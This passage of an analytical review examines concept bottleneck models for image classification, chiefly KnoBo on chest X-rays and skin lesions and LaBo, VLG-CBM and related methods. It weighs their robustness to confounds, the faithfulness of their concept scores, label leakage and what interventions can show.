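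| Model | X-ray, in | X-ray, out | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, in | Skin, out | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo beats the ViT out of distribution by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. LaBo does little better than the linear probe on X-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions, so a bottleneck alone is evidently not enough. One likely reason is that LaBo chooses its concepts using the training images, so the confound can influence the choice.

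However, each confounded test has two equally common classes, so random guessing would score 50%. KnoBo's X-ray average of 58.8% is only nine points higher. It does well when the confound is race (79.0%) or sex (78.6%), but scores 52.3% when it is the source of the scan, 45.3% when it is the patient's position and 38.8% when it is age. A score below 50% means the confound still affects the predictions more than the disease does. Yatskar writes in his research statement that KnoBo can accurately avoid confounds such as age, sex and race, but this claim is too strong for age on X-rays. On skin lesions, KnoBo beats 50% on all five confounds. Its largest gain there is on images from two hospitals, where it scores 77.5%, compared with 10.0% for the ViT and 8.6% for LaBo.

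KnoBo's lower in-distribution scores overstate how much accuracy it gives up for this robustness, because a model can score higher on in-distribution data, where the confound still holds, by exploiting it. When the confound was the source of the X-ray, the ViT scored 99.9% in distribution and 0.1% out of distribution, so it had learned almost nothing but the source.

The ordinary datasets better show how much accuracy KnoBo gives up. On X-rays, it is 0.7 points behind the linear probe and ahead of the ViT. On skin lesions, it trails the ViT by 6.2 points and LaBo by 1.9. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the machine-written skin reports, which are fewer and less reliable than the radiologists' reports.

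Results also vary between diseases. Scheffler writes that KnoBo models identify COVID patients from X-rays more accurately than the best existing models, but on the paper's COVID dataset, KnoBo scores 88.0% and the ViT scores 96.5%.

### Is it the knowledge or the bottleneck?

KnoBo gets medical information that the ViT doesn't, so its lead might have little to do with the bottleneck. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with a control called language-shaped learning (LSL), which fine-tunes the image network on the same concept labels that KnoBo's classifiers use, then trains an ordinary linear probe on the resulting features. LSL therefore learns about the concepts but doesn't have to base its predictions on them. The researchers also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy.

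| Model | X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| LSL | 55.1 | 59.1 |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 48.1 | 69.1 |
| KnoBo with CLIP dot products as scores | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Full KnoBo | 58.8 | 70.5 |

On X-rays, KnoBo gains 28 points over the linear probe and LSL gains 24. Most of the improvement seems to come from the concept labels, which a black box can also use. Without the sign penalty, KnoBo does worse than LSL. But the bottleneck is what makes that penalty possible, because nobody could say which sign to expect for a weight on an unnamed feature. LSL also gives up more accuracy for its robustness, scoring 67.0% on the ordinary X-ray datasets compared with KnoBo's 73.1%.

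On skin lesions, LSL achieves only 7 of the 18 points, and KnoBo without the penalty is still about ten points ahead of LSL. The evidence that the bottleneck itself helps is therefore stronger for skin lesions.

The version of KnoBo that scores concepts with CLIP dot products, as LaBo does, still beats LaBo by 17 points on X-rays and 18 on skin, so most of KnoBo's lead comes from the choice of concepts, the sign penalty and other differences in the linear layer. The trained classifiers matter more on the ordinary skin datasets, where accuracy falls from 78.1% to 70.2% without them.

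Retrieving documents from PubMed adds little to accuracy. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without documents, mean accuracy on the confounded datasets, across in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, was 72.9% for X-rays and 78.4% for skin images. With PubMed, it was 74.3% and 78.3%. GPT-4 can apparently supply most of the relevant medical knowledge without retrieval. The clearer benefit of retrieval is that a doctor can look up the article behind each concept.

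### What the medical students found

Two medical students rated 300 concepts, 30 from each of ten lists, from 1 to 4. For the PubMed lists, the average rating for relevance to diagnosis was 3.70 for X-rays and 3.83 for skin images. Ratings for whether someone could verify the concept from the image were lower, at 2.77 and 3.20. The concepts that GPT-4 wrote without documents were rated slightly higher for relevance and about the same for verifiability.

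Some of the failures are questions that passed KnoBo's filters but can't be answered from a single image. One is whether a skin lesion has changed size over time, and another is whether "worsening consolidation" is visible in a lung. Radiologists can report that a condition has worsened because they compare a scan with earlier ones, but KnoBo's classifier is given only one scan. If it predicts the reports' wording well, it must be using some other sign in the image, so the concept's name misdescribes what the score measures.

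The students' ratings cover the wording of the concepts, not the scores KnoBo gives them. The paper checks the scores only on a small scale. For a few concepts, the students judged the three highest-scoring images, and KnoBo's classifiers found more correct ones than CLIP did. Unlike TBM's evaluation, the paper does not compare human and machine scores across a whole concept list.

*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that interventions on out-of-distribution medical images often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve accuracy. The warning is about medical CBMs in general and is not based on a test of KnoBo.

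KnoBo also needs a large collection of medical images with matching text, which rules out many rare conditions. But it may need less text per concept than the team used. With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, its overall X-ray accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 72.1%. Yatskar wants to use scientific articles as a source of knowledge for prediction problems beyond medical images. His group has also begun training models on drug studies to predict new compounds with properties that a user describes in words.

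## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

LaBo's concepts often don't match their names, judging by the paper's human evaluation. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers a concept and a set of images, and asked them to select the images it describes. They computed two measures from the answers. Factuality is the share of ten images from the concept's class that workers select. Groundability is the share they select of the ten images that CLIP scores highest for the concept. Groundability is the closer test of faithfulness, because a low value means that CLIP's score doesn't track the concept's name.

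The team sampled 20 classes from each dataset and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three workers rated each of the resulting 100 concepts. Every set of images also contained two controls from other classes, and the team generally threw out answers that selected a control, 18% of the total. This removes careless answers, but also correct ones when a control fits a concept like "small and black".

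On ImageNet, LaBo's concepts scored higher on both measures than concepts taken from WordNet or Wikipedia. The averages over all 11 datasets, in per cent, are much less flattering:

| Version | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| LaBo with randomly chosen GPT-3 concepts | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| LaBo with random starting weights | 14.1 | 20.2 |

When CLIP picked the ten best images for one of LaBo's most important concepts, workers typically saw the concept in one or two of them. Without ImageNet, LaBo's averages fall to 21% and 12%.

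CLIP's errors explain only part of this. The CIFAR images are tiny and hard to make out, about 10% of the concepts contained words that workers didn't know, and pairs of workers agreed only 70% of the time. A true concept may also be hidden in a particular photo, which lowers factuality. But these problems affect all three rows of the table, and they don't explain why random choice scores higher on groundability than LaBo's selection function (29.9% versus 8.1% on the human-action dataset). The selection function makes LaBo more accurate but also seems to make its concept scores less faithful.

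Yang and colleagues suggest that their function favours varied and specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to match to images, perhaps because they combine several attributes. Another possible reason is that the function rewards any concept whose CLIP scores separate the classes, even if those scores do not reflect whether an image shows what the concept names.

Some concepts can't be seen in any photo. One of the top three for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one for the Barberton daisy is "named after the city of barberton". Workers marked only 5% of concepts as non-visual, so most of the mismatch has other causes. For the horse in CIFAR-10, the second most important concept is "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about trucks.

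A non-visual concept can still help the classifier, because CLIP turns every sentence into a vector. If the sentence about breeding grounds lands near the vector for "arctic tern", its score in effect measures how well the image matches the class name. LaBo deletes class names from the wording, but that doesn't remove them from the vectors. The LaBo supplement has some evidence of this effect in human-written text. The vectors of concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia overlap more with class-name vectors than the vectors of GPT-3's concepts do, and Yang and colleagues think this is why human-written text gives higher accuracy but worse explanations.

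### Why random concepts can work

Concepts with the wrong meaning often don't make a model less accurate, so test scores can fail to reveal them. Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that randomly selected concepts approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grows. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves a theorem that explains this.

Suppose a network describes each image by a vector z of d numbers, and replace the concepts with k random vectors. Each concept score is then a meaningless mixture of the features. Now take any linear classifier on the original features, w·z + b, and find the linear classifier on the k random scores that comes closest to it. The expected squared error between the two is at most

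λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The error shrinks because a weighted sum of k scores can reproduce whatever part of w lies in the space that the k random vectors span. On average, that part accounts for k/d of w's squared length. Once there are d random vectors, they span the whole space and nothing is left over.

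With LaBo's 50 concepts per class and CLIP's 768 dimensions, the bound reaches zero at 16 classes. Only two of LaBo's 11 datasets have fewer than that. The bound is 35% of its starting value for CIFAR-10, which has 500 concepts, and 54% for the skin tumour dataset, which has 350.

The theorem assumes that the final layer can use any weights, so it doesn't apply directly to LaBo, whose softmax keeps them positive.

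Requiring positive weights restricts LaBo less than it seems to. If all the weights start equal, every class gets the same score. Each weight can then be raised or lowered slightly while staying positive, and only these changes affect which class wins. If the concept vectors span the whole space, small enough changes can reproduce the class ranking of any linear probe without constant terms. However, the resulting class scores are very close together, and training favors wide gaps, so LaBo may never learn such weights. The argument shows only that LaBo could be accurate even if its concepts were meaningless.

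Fewer than d random concepts may be enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a network's features vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. If the features lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions and the original classifier is linear, m random concepts suffice to recover its predictions exactly. The objection could therefore apply even to LaBo's two smallest concept lists. The researchers tested the post-hoc CBM, VLG-CBM and the related Label-Free CBM, but not LaBo. On CIFAR-100, these models did only slightly better than the same number of random concepts.

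Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested whether the concept scores were correct, using synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes for which they knew the true value of every concept. VLG-CBM classified essentially all of the images correctly. But when they replaced its final layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to labels, accuracy fell to 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing among the 36 classes. The original layer had learned to predict the right labels from wrong concept scores, so the model's high accuracy hid the errors. VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from an object detector trained on natural images, which performed poorly on these shapes, so the result may be worse than on photographs.

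### How faithful are LaBo's scores?

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared LaBo's concept scores with human labels. They gave every model the same expert-written concepts, so they did not use GPT-3's sentences. The three tasks were spotting a red pill-shaped object in synthetic scenes (42 concepts), predicting the gender of celebrities from photographs (39 concepts) and identifying bird species (112 concepts).

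The leakage measure compares two simple classifiers that predict the label, one from the true concept values and the other from the model's scores. Both are first trained on the concept whose true values correlate most weakly with the label, then on the weakest two, and so on. The colour of the background, for example, should not help predict whether a scene contains a red pill. If the scores predict the label better than the true values do, the difference is leakage. The measure averages this advantage and runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1.

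Disentanglement also runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each score carries information about only one true concept. The table compares LaBo with an ordinary CBM trained on human concept labels. F1 measures label accuracy and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept accuracy (AUC) | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
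| Shapes | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Faces | Ordinary CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Faces | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Birds | Ordinary CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Birds | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

AUC is normally the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it, so 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Values as low as LaBo's would mean that it tends to score images without a concept higher than images with it, which is implausible for whole lists of concepts. The AUC column is therefore safer to read as a ranking of the models than as a literal measurement.

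The clearest case of a model predicting well from poor concepts is on the face images, where LaBo predicts the label slightly better than the ordinary CBM, although its concept scores are much less accurate and more entangled. The two models leak about equally, so the ordinary CBM's human labels don't prevent leakage.

On birds, LaBo hardly leaks at all, but this isn't much of a success, because the measure only counts cases where the scores predict the label better than the true concepts do, and LaBo's scores predict the species badly. Debole and colleagues attribute the low F1 to LaBo being the only model without a network pretrained on birds. That can't be the whole reason, because the LaBo paper reports 71.8% accuracy on birds with a small CLIP model and no such pretraining. LaBo used thousands of concepts in that paper, compared with 112 in Debole and colleagues' test. They themselves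 suggest that a larger vocabulary lets the scores carry more information about the label, even when the concepts mean nothing.

The test is somewhat unfair to LaBo, which normally chooses concepts that suit CLIP. CLIP's training data also probably included few images like the synthetic scenes. Still, like the human evaluation, the results indicate that a CLIP dot product does not reliably detect named concepts.

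### Limiting the number of concepts

One remedy is to let each class use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class. A low NEC makes it harder for random concepts to approximate a linear probe, and it gives the user a list short enough to read. LaBo's softmax never produces a zero, so its NEC is the total number of concepts, which is 10,000 for birds.

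Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species to test how much the smaller ones matter. LaBo's prediction changed on 81.4% of the images, so its top five concepts don't account for the prediction on most images. The predictions of VLG-CBM, which they trained with an NEC of 5, changed on 0.12%.

They also put a new final layer, with an NEC of 5, on LaBo's concept scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and all results use a small CLIP model.

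| Dataset | Random concepts | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 78.7 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 | 44.8 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet | 18.0 | 24.3 | 59.7 |
| Birds | 25.4 | 42.0 | 60.4 |

With the same CLIP model and all of its concepts, LaBo scores 69.1% on CIFAR-100, so the limit lowers its accuracy by 24 points. It beats random concepts on every dataset, so its concept vectors are more useful than arbitrary directions. This doesn't show that the vectors match their names, because a disguised class name would also do well in this comparison.

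### Better concept labels

VLG-CBM is also designed to improve the concept scores. An object detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around each concept it finds in the training images. VLG-CBM drops concepts that the detector never finds, which removes many non-visual ones, and trains a concept layer on the remaining labels.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that this procedure seriously leaks class labels into the concept labels. To save computation, VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of the classes that the language model linked it to. If "huge yellow bill" can be marked present only in pelican photos, learning that concept is almost the same as learning the label "pelican".

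De Santis and colleagues showed this by replacing the bird concepts with random words. VLG-CBM still came close to black-box accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision, so limiting the number of concepts doesn't prevent this kind of leak. When they ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words. LaBo doesn't have this particular flaw, because CLIP scores a concept the same way whatever the image's class.

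Their own model, M-CBM, starts from the features a black box has already learned. GPT-4.1 names those features and labels about 1,000 images for each. On birds, M-CBM reaches 73.7% with about five concepts per decision, compared with 76.7% for the black box. But it leaks too, since random words do about as well as the real names with ten or more concepts per decision.

Tapli and colleagues instead propose adding a non-linear step inside the network that computes the concept scores, so the model no longer collapses into a single linear classifier. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using irrelevant concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, whereas it made almost no difference in the linear version. Accuracy therefore becomes a more useful warning sign of irrelevant concepts, though Tapli and colleagues say the finished model still needs testing for leakage.

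KnoBo instead trains a classifier for each concept on labels from medical reports. Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments suggest two things to check in such a model. The first is whether the labelling errors follow a pattern. When the researchers flipped 25% of the concept labels at random, the errors largely averaged out and concept accuracy stayed at 98%. Errors that follow a pattern, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, don't average out.

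The second question is whether a concept classifier still works on new data. In one of their tests, post-hoc CBM concepts were 98% accurate on the images used to learn them but 77% accurate on the task images. The final classifier still got every label right, so its accuracy didn't reveal the problem. KnoBo could have the same problem when it moves from scans with reports to scans from another hospital, but the team didn't test this.

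### Interventions and a 2026 comparison

Changing a concept's score by intervention would directly test whether the concept means what its name says. If the score for "black cap" tracks black caps, correcting a wrong score should improve the prediction. Yang and colleagues mention intervention as a benefit of CBMs, but the LaBo paper reports no test of it.

Such a test would be awkward to run. In the toy model, a birdwatcher could set "black cap" to 1, but LaBo's scores are dot products, and no particular value means "present". LaBo may also have several concepts that describe the same cap in different words, and the birdwatcher would have to correct all of them. Since keeping only the top five concepts changes most of LaBo's answers, correcting one or two might have little effect.

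De Santis and colleagues describe a case in which M-CBM misdiagnosed a skin lesion after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis, but a single image doesn't show how often such interventions work.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare LaBo and VLG-CBM with their own method, which filters the detector's concept labels and adds training images for rare concepts. All three use the same small CLIP model. On birds, their method scores 75.5%, VLG-CBM 74.4% and LaBo 63.4%. On the species each model handles worst, they score 25.0%, 20.0% and 16.7%, respectively.

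They also report a combined score for accuracy and concept quality. It counts a test image only if the label is right and the concepts used are specific to the class, cover the candidate concepts well and don't repeat each other. With ten effective concepts, their method gets 75% on birds, LaBo 69% and VLG-CBM 67%. LaBo's 69% is puzzling because this score can't exceed the model's accuracy, which they give as 63.4%. The two numbers may come from different versions of LaBo.

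LaBo's narrow lead over VLG-CBM on this score is also weak evidence that its concepts are more faithful. Li and Huai compute all three quality criteria from similarities between embeddings, without having a person check, for example, whether the bird in a photo has a black cap. Their own method selects concepts by the same criteria.
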